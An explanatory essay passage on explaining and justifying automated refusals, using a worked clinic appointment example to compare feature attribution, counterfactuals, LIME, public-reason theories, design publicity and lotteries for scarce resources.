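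Adding a human reviewer may not solve the problem either. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with help from AI. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. If so, a more accurate system can lead the reviewer to consider applicants less carefully.

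Grant and colleagues still face a hard case. If an opaque system really did send more appointments to the patients who needed them most, some patients might prefer it to a more considerate process that made more mistakes. So the objection to opacity, though serious, may not always be decisive.

### Planning a life

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) describes a hypothetical system called GOV-1 that selects people for all government jobs using a questionnaire. No human panel or other program would choose better candidates. Applicants can ask for a review by a different system, the government takes responsibility for mistakes, and the public trusts GOV-1. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers.

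A student who hopes to work for the government therefore cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or a place on an exchange programme. She may have given up a role in the student union for an extra maths course that did not improve her chances. She also cannot sensibly weigh a government career against her other goals, such as having a family or learning the sitar. Vaassen concludes that an opaque system can undermine people's autonomy, their ability to shape their own lives, even if it is accurate and fair.

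Vaassen relies on a theory of causation in which one thing explains another if changing the first, while holding other causes fixed, changes the second or its probability. People who don't know the causes of a decision therefore don't know how to influence it. The government could truthfully justify GOV-1's choices by saying that GOV-1 picks the best candidates, but this would not help the student decide what to do.

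A causal account can also be useless. An applicant would not be helped by a list of the nodes that fired in a neural network, or by learning of a factor that raises one small group's chances by 0.02%. Vaassen wants people to know which changes reliably make a difference across many cases. For example, they should know if applicants without a degree almost always fail.

The argument works well for jobs and loans, which people can prepare for, but less well for medical need, because D shouldn't be trying to become a more urgent case. The argument also supports telling people how a system works before they apply, so an explanation in a refusal letter may come too late. Publishing the rule can stop insiders from being the only people who know how to prepare, but when supply is fixed, information that helps one applicant can hurt another. If D learns how to improve the attendance forecast and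 takes the last appointment, C loses it.

Of these philosophers, only Vaassen asks for a causal account alone. Vredenburgh wants both a normative and a causal account, though not a history of each decision. Lazar's standards also require both, since people need a justification to judge what the powerful decided and a causal account to judge how they decided it. Grant and colleagues instead defend the proper consideration of applicants, which neither kind of account can replace.

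### Dividing up D's score

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the explanations people have moral reasons to want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. This raises a practical difficulty for all these arguments, though how serious it is depends on the system. The clinic's scoring rule is simple enough to explain with arithmetic, so it is useful for seeing what the standard methods do.

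Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. An additive attribution has this form:

score = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

The baseline, φ₀, is usually the average score in some comparison group. Each of the other terms is the amount by which one input raised or lowered the applicant's score relative to that baseline. When the score is a weighted sum, as it is at the clinic, the contribution of input i is:

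φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the input's weight, xᵢ is the applicant's value and mᵢ is the group's average value. The five patients' totals average 6.72, and D's contributions are as follows.

| Input | Weight | D's value | Group average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.6 | 7 | 6.8 | +0.12 |
| Waiting time | 0.3 | 6 | 6.4 | −0.12 |
| Predicted attendance | 0.1 | 3 | 7.2 | −0.42 |

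Adding these to the baseline gives D's total: 6.72 + 0.12 − 0.12 − 0.42 = 6.30. Urgency and waiting time cancel out, so attendance accounts for the whole gap between D and the average patient, even though it has the smallest weight. Someone who knew only the weights would probably not have guessed this.

The contributions depend on the comparison group. If the clinic compares D only with C, the baseline is 6.60, urgency contributes nothing, waiting time contributes +0.30 and attendance contributes −0.60. D's score is still 6.30, but waiting time now raises it instead of lowering it. Both attributions are correct, because D has waited less than the average patient but longer than C. If the clinic wrote to D that "your waiting time lowered your score", it would need to specify the comparison group.

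Attribution is harder when inputs interact. Suppose a program gives an extra point only to patients who are very urgent and have waited a long time. To divide the credit for that point, we can start with a patient who meets neither condition and add the conditions one at a time. If we add urgency first, the score doesn't change until we add waiting time, which seems to earn the whole point. If we add them in the other order, urgency seems to earn it. The Shapley value, a common solution from game theory, averages the results over every order and so gives each input half a point. This is a sensible way to share the credit, but a patient who read "urgency: +0.5" might wrongly think that urgency alone would have earned half a point.

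### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. D needed more than C's 6.6 points. Urgency and waiting time gave D 4.2 + 1.8 = 6.0 points, so attendance had to contribute more than 0.6. Attendance has a weight of 0.1, so D would have got the appointment with a predicted attendance above 6, if nothing else had changed.

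The clinic could state this in one sentence, and could find it without looking inside the program by submitting altered copies of D's file until the result changed. But it could also truthfully tell D that either a waiting score above 7 or an urgency score above 7.5 would have been enough. Programs that generate counterfactuals often look for the smallest change. In points, that would be the change in urgency, so the clinic would send D a letter explaining that a slightly sicker patient would have got an appointment.

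Vaassen notes that what counts as a small change depends on a person's circumstances. A mortgage applicant may find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move to another postcode, or the reverse. Offering several realistic options would be better, though Vaassen is unsure whether this is feasible.

D's counterfactual is also true only for this week's patients. Next week the competition may be stronger, and an attendance forecast of 7 might not be enough. The counterfactual doesn't show whether the original forecast of 3 was correct either, which D would need to know to overturn the refusal.

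### Imitating a complicated model

LIME, the method that Babic and colleagues criticised in the kidney example, produces a local surrogate, a simple formula that approximates a complicated model near one applicant's case. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file and runs them through the original model. It then fits the formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the real file.

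This could recover the correct weights for the clinic's actual scoring rule, because that rule is already a simple formula. But if the agent instead added 0.9 points for any attendance forecast of 5 or more and 0.3 points for anything lower, A, B and C would still get the appointments, and D would still lose to C by 6.3 to 6.6.

If the altered copies of D's file had forecasts between 2 and 4, each would get 0.3 points for attendance, so the surrogate would give attendance a weight of zero. It would match the original model on every copy, but D would wrongly conclude that attendance had made no difference, when a forecast of 5 would have raised D's score to 6.9 and secured the appointment. Copies with forecasts from 0 to 10 would show that attendance matters, but a straight-line formula would wrongly suggest that every extra point helps.

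Offices can usefully test a surrogate by checking whether it agrees with the original model on new cases, but in this example the surrogate would pass any test that used only files close to D's. Vaassen points out that all explanations leave out details, so the possibility of error is no reason to reject these methods altogether. But each use requires its own evidence that the method is reliable enough.

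In experiments so far, according to Buijsman, showing people feature scores or counterfactuals alongside an AI system's answers has improved their decisions little or not at all. They were also no better at predicting what the system would do with new inputs, which suggests that the explanations had not helped them understand it. A few studies found more benefit from explanations designed to make the system's answers easy to check. The participants were mostly using AI to make decisions, so the results may not apply directly to people an AI system has refused.

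Buijsman proposes keeping opaque systems away from the decisions that people most need explained. In one example, an insurer's software pays claims that score highly and passes the rest to employees. They assess those claims without the software's help, so every refusal comes from a person who can explain it.

This could suit programmes like the Medicare pilot, where approving one request doesn't use up another patient's place. It would not work at the clinic, because once the agent had booked A, B and C, a human would have no places left to give D or E.

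### When the account names only a proxy

Even if the attribution is perfectly accurate, D may learn that attendance contributed −0.42 but not why the clinic counts attendance or whether it should. The forecast is a proxy for whether D would use the appointment, and it may depend on other proxies, such as how far away D lives.

Vredenburgh gives a real example of how hard it can be to use a causal explanation that doesn't say why an input was counted. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

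Vredenburgh argues that people who learn they were denied a job because of their credit score are unlikely to know that the employer used it as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor one. They need to know why the employer thought the score was relevant before they can effectively challenge it.

This is a good reason to add a justification to a causal account, but not to omit the causal account. Behm's father could recognise possible discrimination only because he knew about the test result. Knowing what the algorithm predicted also let researchers trace the racial gap in the hospital programme to its use of cost as a proxy for need, a problem that a justification mentioning only need would have hidden.

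If the clinic tells D that predicted attendance decided the case, D can ask what the forecast was based on and perhaps show that it was wrong. Other patients can ask whether it penalises people who live far away or cannot afford transport. The clinic may have good answers, but patients who receive the second letter won't know there is a forecast to ask about.

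## The case for justifying the rule to the public

The clinic's attendance forecast affects every patient who asks for an appointment, including those who get one. Some philosophers and lawyers therefore think the clinic should focus more on justifying its rule to everyone the system governs than on justifying each refusal. On this view, D is still owed a justification, but mainly as a member of the public asking whether the rule is fair to everybody.

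### Rules that everyone could accept

This view comes from the public justification tradition in political philosophy. John Rawls gave the best-known version in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought free people who reason well will always disagree about religion and how to live. When they settle basic questions of law and justice, they should therefore rely on "public reason", meaning values and facts they can expect other reasonable citizens to accept. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, borrows an example from David Estlund. Even if the Pope really knew God's will, that would not entitle a state to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

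T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) proposes a test for conduct in general, under which an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To apply the test, we compare the objections individuals could raise to a rule with those others could raise to the alternatives. A patient who lives far from the clinic might object that she will keep losing appointments because of the forecast. Another might object to dropping the forecast because he would wait longer while slots went unused. Scanlon compares these complaints one person at a time, so small gains to many patients do not simply add up to outweigh one patient's serious loss.

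Gerald Gaus argued in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) that people can accept a rule for different reasons, as long as each person has a good enough reason, by their own standards, to prefer the rule to having no rule. One patient might accept the forecast because it saves public money, and another because it shortens the queue.

In *The Right to Justification* (2012), Rainer Forst argues that everyone has a basic right to reasons for the rules that bind them. Those reasons must be reciprocal, so that nobody claims a privilege they would deny to others, and general, so that nobody affected is left out. Forst also wants people to take part in justifying the rules, not just hear the result.

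A clinic may not have to meet any of these standards. Rawls mainly had constitutions and basic justice in mind, and an appointments rule is a much smaller matter. But Binns points out that some philosophers, including Gaus, extend the requirement to decision-making power in general.

### From laws to algorithms

Binns uses public reason to settle disputes between the people who run a system and the people it refuses. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, the bank might defend itself by citing the past success of its machine-learning methods, which the customer might distrust. Accountability would be a formality if the bank's standards always settled the dispute, but if the customer's always did, one person with unusual standards could successfully object to even an accurate and responsible system.

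Binns's solution is to require the bank to defend its system by moral and factual standards that all reasonable people could accept. Factual standards matter because people can reasonably disagree about what a model's predictions show. Being a woman may correlate with careful driving without causing it, so an insurer that relies on the correlation may have to defend doing so. Some online lenders have considered how fast applicants scroll and whether they use capital letters correctly. These lenders might be able to show that such habits predict repayment, but they would find it harder to show that borrowers should accept them as grounds for refusal.

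Public reason also limits which objections applicants can validly raise. Suppose landlords used to favour tenants of one religion, and a rental agency removes that bias from its software. The tenants who lose their advantage have no valid objection, because religion was never a reason everyone could accept for preferring some tenants over others. Similarly, D cannot object to the clinic's rule just because C won under it, but must raise an objection that would count for anyone in the same position.

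Binns thinks an opaque system can sometimes meet this standard, because the system's goal may matter more than how it reaches each result. But if an office can say only that a neural network produced the decision, the public may conclude that the office has failed to justify it.

### Publishing the design

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) set out in *Transparency as design publicity* what an office should publish so that people can judge its decisions. They think explanations of single cases are a poor basis for that judgement. Telling a borrower that a higher income would have changed the result assumes that income should count, and indirect discrimination is visible only across many decisions.

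Their alternative, "design publicity", has four parts:

- the system's goal, any moral limits on it, and why they are worth pursuing
- how the designers turned the goal and limits into something measurable
- how well the system performs, and how the designers tested it
- proof that the office applies the same rule to everyone

The main example is a stadium that might use face recognition to keep out terrorists. The owners want to prevent an attack without disrupting the match too much or treating any group unfairly. The vendor has to disclose how the software balances those aims. Here the software maximises the share of correct classifications, so letting in a terrorist counts as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. The vendor defines fairness as equal error rates across race and gender groups, and publishes the actual rates.

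Security experts and campaigners could raise objections without knowing how the software recognises a face. The experts could say that missing a terrorist is far worse than annoying a fan, and the campaigners could say that the database of suspects is racially biased.

Loi and colleagues also argue that a good design can justify individual decisions that turn out to be mistaken. They borrow Rawls's idea that if a society's institutions are just, and officials administer them impartially, the shares people end up with are also just. They treat an algorithm as an institution, so if the office can defend the algorithm's design and applies it consistently, each decision has a "procedural justification", even if the prediction behind it was wrong.

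A lender, for example, will sometimes refuse people who would have repaid. It cannot avoid every such mistake, because some of the information it needs does not exist, some is too expensive to collect, and some would invade people's privacy if collected. Perfect prediction may also be impossible when the outcome depends on people's free choices.

A borrower who was refused a loan might accept all this and still ask for an exception. Loi and colleagues respond with the example of a hospital that uses a lottery to allocate life-saving treatment. When the head physician's son needs the treatment, the person in charge skips the lottery and gives it to him. Making an exception only for him fails to respect the other patients as equals, and making one for everyone who wanted it would defeat the purpose of the lottery.

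Consistency is not enough, since an office can apply a discriminatory rule consistently. But Loi and colleagues think it is necessary, and are therefore wary of models that keep learning while in use. Such a model could give identical applicants different answers a month apart, so the office should announce each change and show that the improvement is worth the inconsistency.

### Publishing the clinic's rule

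If the clinic adopted this scheme, it would first publish its goals, which might be to see the patients who most need a doctor and to avoid empty slots. Few patients would object to either.

It would then have to explain how it measures them. Under its weights, six points of predicted attendance are worth one point of urgency, and C's forecast is six points higher than D's. Nobody could have worked out from the goals that the clinic was in effect treating C as one point more urgent than D, when the two were equally urgent.

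The clinic could also pursue the same goals by ranking patients on urgency and waiting time, with their present weights, and using the forecast only to break ties. Or it could estimate how much need the appointment would meet by treating a forecast of 3 as a 30% chance of attending and multiplying the rest of the patient's score by 0.3.

| How the clinic uses the forecast | Ranking | Appointments |
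|---|---|---|
| Adds it with a weight of 0.1 (the current rule) | B, A, C, D, E | A, B, C |
| Multiplies the rest of the score by it | B, A, C, E, D | A, B, C |
| Uses it only to break ties | B, A, D, C, E | A, B, D |

D ranks fourth under the current rule, last under the second rule, and third under the final one. So the clinic has to defend its formula as well as its goals.

Next, the clinic would publish evidence about its forecasts. Suppose they are accurate, so that three in ten patients with a forecast of 3 would attend. If D is one of those three, refusing D because of the forecast was a mistake, but Loi and colleagues would still consider the refusal justified if the rest of the design was sound.

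However, the clinic may struggle to show that its forecasts are accurate for patients like D, because it refuses many of them and never learns whether they would have come. It could test the forecast on records from before the forecast was introduced, and check separately whether it underestimates how likely people who live far away are to attend. Even an accurate forecast would not settle whether patients should lose appointments because they have no car.

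Finally, the clinic would have to prove that it applies the published rule to everyone. At present it can't, because its agent does not follow that rule. D's refusal therefore has no procedural justification. To justify a rule to the public, the clinic needs a true causal account of how its system generally decides, even if it never explains D's own case to D.

### Who justifies what to whom

Gillis and Simons argue in *Explanation < Justification* (2019) that the right form of explanation depends on who is justifying what to whom. They imagine a driver who wakes up in hospital, paralysed, and asks why the car crashed. The investigator's report describes the forces on the wheel hub and the molecules in the bodywork. The report may be accurate, but the driver wants Ford to say why the wheel came off a month after Ford serviced the car.

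They think technical explanations can help companies avoid harder questions. For example, Facebook could let users see how their news feed would change if they were female or lived in California. Users might then feel they understood the feed, but they would not know why Facebook chose to rank posts by engagement and relevance.

Gillis and Simons want institutions to justify their choices mainly to regulators with the resources and powers to challenge them. Research shows that consumers struggle to understand even simple disclosures. At a minimum, a company should tell the regulator its goals, what its model predicts, which data and features it uses, and how people and software share the decision. It should also give reasons for each choice. Under this scheme, the company behind the hospital program would have had to defend its choice to predict costs.

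*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* questions whether the reasons have to come from the decision-maker, since outsiders may find a better explanation in social habits that the decision-maker has never noticed. Similarly, the researchers who examined the hospital program connected its low scores for Black patients to barriers to care. But outsiders cannot decide for an institution what its goals should be, so it still has to defend them.

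In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk worries that relying on technical disclosure gives too much power to experts, who often come from the companies that build the systems. She wants officials to give the public a "system-level justification", explaining why a system pursues a particular target, how well it does so, and who gains and loses from it.

Her best example comes from 2020, when the UK government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. It used an algorithm to set grades from each school's past results and its ranking of its students. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. A counterfactual explanation for one of them might have been that a higher class rank would have led to a better grade. The government's justification, that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages,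 was more revealing because people could see how that choice had harmed particular students.

After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. Pamuk notes that the algorithm broke no law and would have met Lazar's procedural standards. The case supports her claim that the public judges such systems by political standards as well as legal ones. But students had already received their grades, and many would probably have protested whatever reasons the government gave.

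Pamuk contrasts this with Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses software to help decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate. The county published much of its data and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased. Pamuk says officials never defended their choices in a forum that would reach the families most affected.

She also argues that individual explanations can increase the state's power over people. If a child-protection system told parents that they could keep their child by moving house, most would feel they had to obey, even without knowing whether the demand made sense.

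### Judging systems by their results

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes, partly because it is hard to find out which factors made the difference to a decision. People also often want to know why a factor counted, and software has no reasons of its own to give. A right to that explanation would require banks, hospitals and governments to be far more open than anyone expected when people made the decisions.

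Taylor argues that if a system keeps favouring the rich or producing racist outcomes, that is reason enough to object to it, whatever is happening inside it. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what men feel.

But Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect fairness and autonomy. And as the hospital program showed, people have to decide what the system is for before they can judge its outcomes.

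The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure uses Rawls's idea of public reason to defend the opposite conclusion, that AI must be explainable if it makes high-stakes decisions. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that public reason requires only good reasons for permitting the AI's use, not knowledge of how it works. Regulators can provide those reasons for some opaque medical tools, at least the less risky ones, by testing their accuracy and safety.

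Da Silva's argument has the same limit as the comparison with paracetamol, because tests cannot settle whom an allocation should favour. The public probably doesn't need to know how the attendance forecast works, but it does need to know that the clinic uses one and how much it counts.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of 34 publications, found no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable and no trend towards one.

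### When people disagree about the rule

Scarcity makes it hard to find a rule that everyone accepts. E, who has waited longest, would benefit if waiting time counted for more, while A would benefit if urgency counted for more. If each patient had a veto, the clinic could not adopt any rule, but it would still have three appointments to give out.

Rawls and Scanlon count only reasonable objections, so E would need an objection that applied to anyone who had waited as long. This excludes purely selfish complaints, but people can also disagree in good faith about how to weigh need against waiting. Gaus requires only that each person prefer the rule to having no rule. Several rules might meet that test, and people would still have to choose between them.

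Loi and colleagues think an office should publish its choices, face criticism and be prepared to change them, but they do not expect it to persuade everyone. Pamuk thinks the search for agreement is a mistake. She argues that Binns's appeal to values nobody could reasonably reject leaves citizens to receive justifications instead of arguing about them. She thinks officials should be free to give partisan reasons, and people should be free to oppose them in public hearings, protests and the press.

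This is a fair criticism, since Binns does not say how people would reach agreement. But in ordinary politics, a small group can lose every time. If most patients own cars, they may support a rule that penalises those who can't easily get to the clinic. Scanlon's test gives that minority an objection that doesn't depend on how many people share it. The two approaches can be combined by using politics to choose among the rules that pass the test.

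### When the file is wrong

A sound rule does little to help someone whose file contains a mistake. Rubel, Castro and Pham's *What We Informationally Owe Each Other* describes an Arkansas woman who lost a job at the Red Cross because a background-check company confused her with an Illinois woman of the same name who had faced a drugs charge. The company held enough information to tell them apart, including the applicant's address, but its "instant" search did not use it. The applicant later found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports about her.

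In another case, Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move in with her after an accident left him unable to walk, speak or care for himself. The landlord's screening software reported that he had a disqualifying criminal record, and the building's manager refused him. He had never been convicted of a crime. The report gave no date, charge or outcome, so his mother couldn't dispute the specifics and the manager couldn't check them.

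Rubel and colleagues ask whether the people subject to a system could reasonably endorse it. The answer depends on how reliable the system is, what is at stake, how it distributes burdens, and whether it penalises people for things they are not responsible for. Both background-check systems seem to fail this test, so having to defend them in public might have exposed their faults. But Rubel and colleagues think the families were also wronged in a separate way, because neither knew what was in the files until the damage was done, and that could happen even with a much better system.

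Loi and colleagues accept that a justified system will sometimes be wrong, but their argument excuses only mistakes that an office cannot reasonably avoid. The clinic can't know for certain whether D will attend. If its agent misreads D's referral date, however, the clinic could reasonably have avoided the mistake, since the right date is in the referral letter and D could confirm it in seconds.

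The clinic could publish the agent's error rate. If the agent misread one file in 200, it would make a mistake about 50 of every 10,000 patients, but those patients could not learn from the rate that they were affected. The clinic would also have treated them inconsistently. It would have ranked D below someone with the same urgency, forecast and true waiting time, and Loi and colleagues say an office must not allow that sort of difference.

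Public justification can therefore support a person's claim to some information about their own case. D could reasonably reject a rule that hid the referral date, because showing it would hardly burden the clinic.

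## Refusing people who qualify

All five of the clinic's patients needed a doctor, and it would have seen them all if it had five appointments to give. It refused D only because three others ranked higher. A bank that rejects a borrower for earning less than its minimum can justify the decision by citing its rule and the borrower's file. But nothing in D's file alone is a reason to refuse D, so the clinic has to justify its decision by comparing D with the patients it chose.

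A comparative refusal can therefore be wrong even if the clinic has every fact about D right. If C's attendance forecast should have been 5 instead of 9, C's total would fall from 6.6 to 6.2, just below D's 6.3.

### What D needs to know about C

C's lead of 0.6 on attendance outweighed D's lead of 0.3 on waiting time. To justify the refusal, the clinic would have to tell D something like this:

> Another patient's need was as urgent as yours. You had waited slightly longer, but we thought the other patient was much more likely to attend. We gave that more weight because nobody else can use a missed appointment.

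D could argue with this letter, which is a point in its favour. But D also learns from it how urgent C's problem is, information that C gave the clinic to get treatment. In a small town, D may know who got the appointment.

The clinic could instead describe the successful patients as a group. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a loan refusal written this way. The borrower had an income of 1,000 and two recent defaults, while successful applicants had incomes above 1,500 and no defaults. The clinic could write that the patients it saw scored 7 to 9 for urgency, 4 to 8 for waiting and 8 or 9 for attendance. D would see at once that only the attendance forecast of 3 fell outside these ranges.

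However, group descriptions can mislead. In a related example from the same paper, an income of 1,200 would have been enough for a borrower with no recent defaults, so the incomes of successful applicants were a poor guide to how much that borrower needed to earn.

A group of three also gives C little privacy. Suppose the clinic publishes its weights and tells D that the lowest successful total was 6.6. If all scores are whole numbers, 21 combinations produce that total, but only one fits the ranges in the letter, so D could work out all of C's scores: 7 for urgency, 5 for waiting and 9 for attendance.

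Ranges are safer when there are hundreds of successful applicants. A small clinic might do better to give D their own scores, the weights and the cut-off, and let an independent reviewer compare the full files. D would know that they fell 0.3 short, but would have to trust the reviewer's comparison with C.

### If C cancels

Suppose C cancels the next day. D moves up to third and gets the appointment, although D's total is still 6.3 and the forecast is still 3. The forecast was a reason to choose C over D, but not a reason to refuse to see D. This differs from refusing a borrower who earns too little, because that reason still applies if another applicant withdraws.

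E misses out both before and after C cancels, but for different reasons. E was slightly less likely than C to attend, which lowered E's score by 0.2 of a point relative to C's. E is more likely than D to attend, which raises E's score by 0.4 relative to D's, and E now loses only because D's need is more urgent. A letter that gave E's attendance forecast as the reason for refusal would have been partly right before C cancelled and wrong afterwards.

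The clinic can avoid this by saying when it ranked the patients. It can write "On Monday you ranked fourth for three appointments," which is still true after C cancels, instead of falsely writing "You did not meet our criteria."

### Principles for ranking people

People disagree about which standard to use when comparing those who qualify. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) assesses eight principles for allocating treatments such as organs and vaccines. It argues that medical facts alone cannot determine who comes first, because somebody has to decide which facts matter.

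| Aim | Principles | Verdict of Persad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Treat people equally | Lottery | Use |
| | First come, first served | Reject |
| Favour the worst-off | Sickest first | Reject |
| | Youngest first | Use |
| Do the most good | Save the most lives | Use |
| | Save the most years of life | Use |
| Promote or reward usefulness | Favour people whose work will save others | Use only in some public health emergencies |
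| | Reward past service, such as donating an organ | Use only for irreplaceable people who made serious sacrifices |

None of these principles is enough on its own. A lottery ignores whether a patient stands to gain 40 years or four months. But Persad and colleagues think ignoring something relevant is less serious than relying on something irrelevant, since another principle can account for what a lottery ignores. They reject "first come, first served" because it favours people who hear about a treatment early, travel quickly and don't have to fit queuing around work or children. They reject "sickest first" because it ignores how much treatment would help, and because a patient who is healthier today may be worse off later.

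The clinic gives 90% of its weight to urgency and waiting time, the two considerations behind the principles they reject. Its use of urgency is easier to defend than their rejection implies, because they were writing about life-saving treatments that are always scarce, and they acknowledge that treating the sickest first makes more sense when a shortage is temporary. If the clinic can see E next week, putting A first only delays E's appointment. Their objection to queues applies more directly to the clinic's use of waiting time, because some patients get a referral sooner than others for reasons unrelated to need.

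Who gets a refusal letter depends on the principle chosen. Ranking by waiting time alone would give the appointments to E, B and D. Ranking by predicted attendance alone would give them to A, B and C, though attendance is only a rough proxy for benefit. Ranking by urgency alone would give one appointment to A and leave B, C and D tied for the other two. A lottery would give every patient a 60% chance of an appointment.

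Persad and colleagues propose a "complete lives system" that combines several principles and gives the highest priority to people aged roughly 15 to 40. They respond to the objection that this discriminates against older people by pointing out that everyone who is 65 was once 25. That answers the charge that the system singles out a fixed group, but a 65-year-old might accept it and still think the system gives age too much weight.

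### Weights for donor organs

Most real systems combine principles, so they also need a weight for each one. Since 2023 the United States has allocated donor lungs by "continuous distribution", which combines factors into a single score instead of first sorting patients into classes. This removes the sharp boundaries between classes but makes the weights more important.

The older US points systems already had this problem. Persad and colleagues described in 2009 how these systems combined urgency, waiting time and prognosis in different proportions for different organs. Waiting time mattered most for kidneys, while urgency mattered much more for hearts. The same two patients could therefore be ranked in opposite orders depending on which organ they needed. This may well be justified, since dialysis can keep many kidney patients alive while they wait. But a patient told only that the system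 considered urgency, waiting time and prognosis would not hear that justification, or know to ask for it.

At the clinic, C beats D because attendance has a weight of 0.1. With the other weights unchanged, C and D would tie at 0.05, and D would win at anything lower. A manager could sensibly defend either 0.1 or 0.04 by saying that empty slots are wasteful but need matters far more. To justify refusing D, the manager has to explain why the weight should be above 0.05, and a general statement of the clinic's values won't do that.

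Persad and colleagues also describe how people got round the official rules. Some transplant centres misrepresented their patients' health to move them up the list, and some well-off patients joined several lists. Doctors who thought prognosis should count for more sometimes told patients that another illness made a transplant unsafe, when their real reason was that someone else would benefit more from the organ. Patients who believed them thought they didn't qualify, so they had no reason to ask how they compared with anyone else.

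### Fair rationing when people disagree

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin developed "accountability for reasonableness", a widely used answer to disagreements about rationing. According to *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, it relies on a distinction between a right decision and a legitimate one. Someone can think a jury reached the wrong verdict and still accept its authority because the trial was fair. Similarly, D might think attendance shouldn't count but accept a ranking that came from a fair process.

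*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* sets out four conditions for such a process:

- **Relevance:** the decision rests on evidence and principles that fair-minded people can agree are relevant. Fair-minded people are those who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other.
- **Publicity:** the decision and the reasons for it are open to the public.
- **Appeals:** people can challenge the decision, and the institution can revise it in response.
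- **Enforcement:** voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the institution meets the other three conditions.

The clinic's formula might meet the relevance condition, since urgency, waiting time and empty slots all bear on who should get an appointment. But it fails the publicity condition, because the clinic has published a different rule. Appeals are also harder to arrange for a clinic than for a bank. If D wins an appeal after C has seen the doctor, the clinic can't give D the same slot, so it would need to keep a slot in reserve or put D at the front of next week's list.

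These conditions don't settle who should choose the criteria. *Who decides who goes first?* argues that the choice of decision-maker can make fairness and legitimacy easier or harder to achieve. At the clinic, a manager judged on filling slots has a reason to want attendance weighted heavily.

Even a well-chosen group may agree on which factors are relevant but not on how much each should count. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, objects that Daniels leaves people to settle frequent conflicts of values by intuition. He also thinks the framework gives cost-effectiveness too large a role, which can sacrifice individuals for groups. The first objection applies well to the clinic, where fair-minded people could accept attendance as relevant and still disagree over whether its weight should be 0.1 or 0.04. The process can give the clinic the authority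 to choose a weight, but D will still want to know why it chose that one.

### When to draw lots

If the clinic cannot find a good reason to prefer C to D, it could draw lots. The best-known defence of drawing lots comes from the philosopher John Broome. *Allocative fairness* (2025) describes his work as the starting point for recent writing on the subject. Broome thinks fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a reason to give someone a good, specifically a duty owed to that person. It might come from their need, for example, or from a debt of gratitude.

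Piller points out in *Treating Broome Fairly* that if two people have equal claims to one dose of medicine, the only perfectly fair option is to give it to neither. That would usually be a terrible waste, so other moral reasons outweigh fairness. A lottery is the next best option. Its result is unequal, but it gives each person the same chance, which is fairer than simply handing the dose to one of them.

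Broome's definition also changes how C and D compare. The clinic arguably owes patients something because of how urgent their need is and how long they have waited, but C's likelihood of attending matters mainly because an empty slot helps nobody. That likelihood is a reason to choose C, but not part of C's claim. If only urgency and waiting time count as claims, D leads by 6.0 to 5.7, and a lottery weighted in proportion to these scores would give D a 51% chance.

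Brad Hooker, another philosopher, objects to weighted lotteries. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger. Giving him even one chance in a thousand seems wrong. Piller replies that Broome's theory does not require a lottery here, because it would be very unfair if the much weaker claim won. But when claims are split 51 to 49, denying the person with the slightly weaker claim any chance seems worse than letting that person win. Broome recommends lotteries when fairness is important and the claims are equal or roughly equal.

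The clinic might still decide that avoiding an empty slot matters more than fairness between C and D, in which case it should say so. But if it draws lots, it can write a short and complete letter:

> You and another patient had almost equal claims to our last appointment. We drew lots between you, and the other patient won.

This is a causal explanation, because the draw decided the outcome, and also a justification, because a draw is fair when claims are this close. It also reveals very little about C. A lottery may be the most honest reason the clinic can give in such a case, provided that it really held one. But if the draw were between A and E, whose urgency scores are 9 and 4, the letter would conceal a serious difference.

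*We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources* argues that decision-makers can often find real differences between people who seem to be tied. Whether the clinic can depends on how accurate its forecasts are. C's lead of 0.3 corresponds to three points of predicted attendance. If the forecasts are often wrong by that much, the clinic doesn't know which of the two should rank higher under its own rule.

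Many institutions prefer a tie-breaker, which is a factor that counts only when people are equal on the main criteria. Jølstad and Gustavsson (2023) note in *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting* that about half of 26 US state guidelines for the COVID-19 pandemic included tie-breakers. Australian guidelines first sorted patients into high and low priority, then suggested using past disadvantage or being a health worker to choose within the high-priority group. With categories that broad, ties would be common, so a supposedly minor factor would settle many cases.

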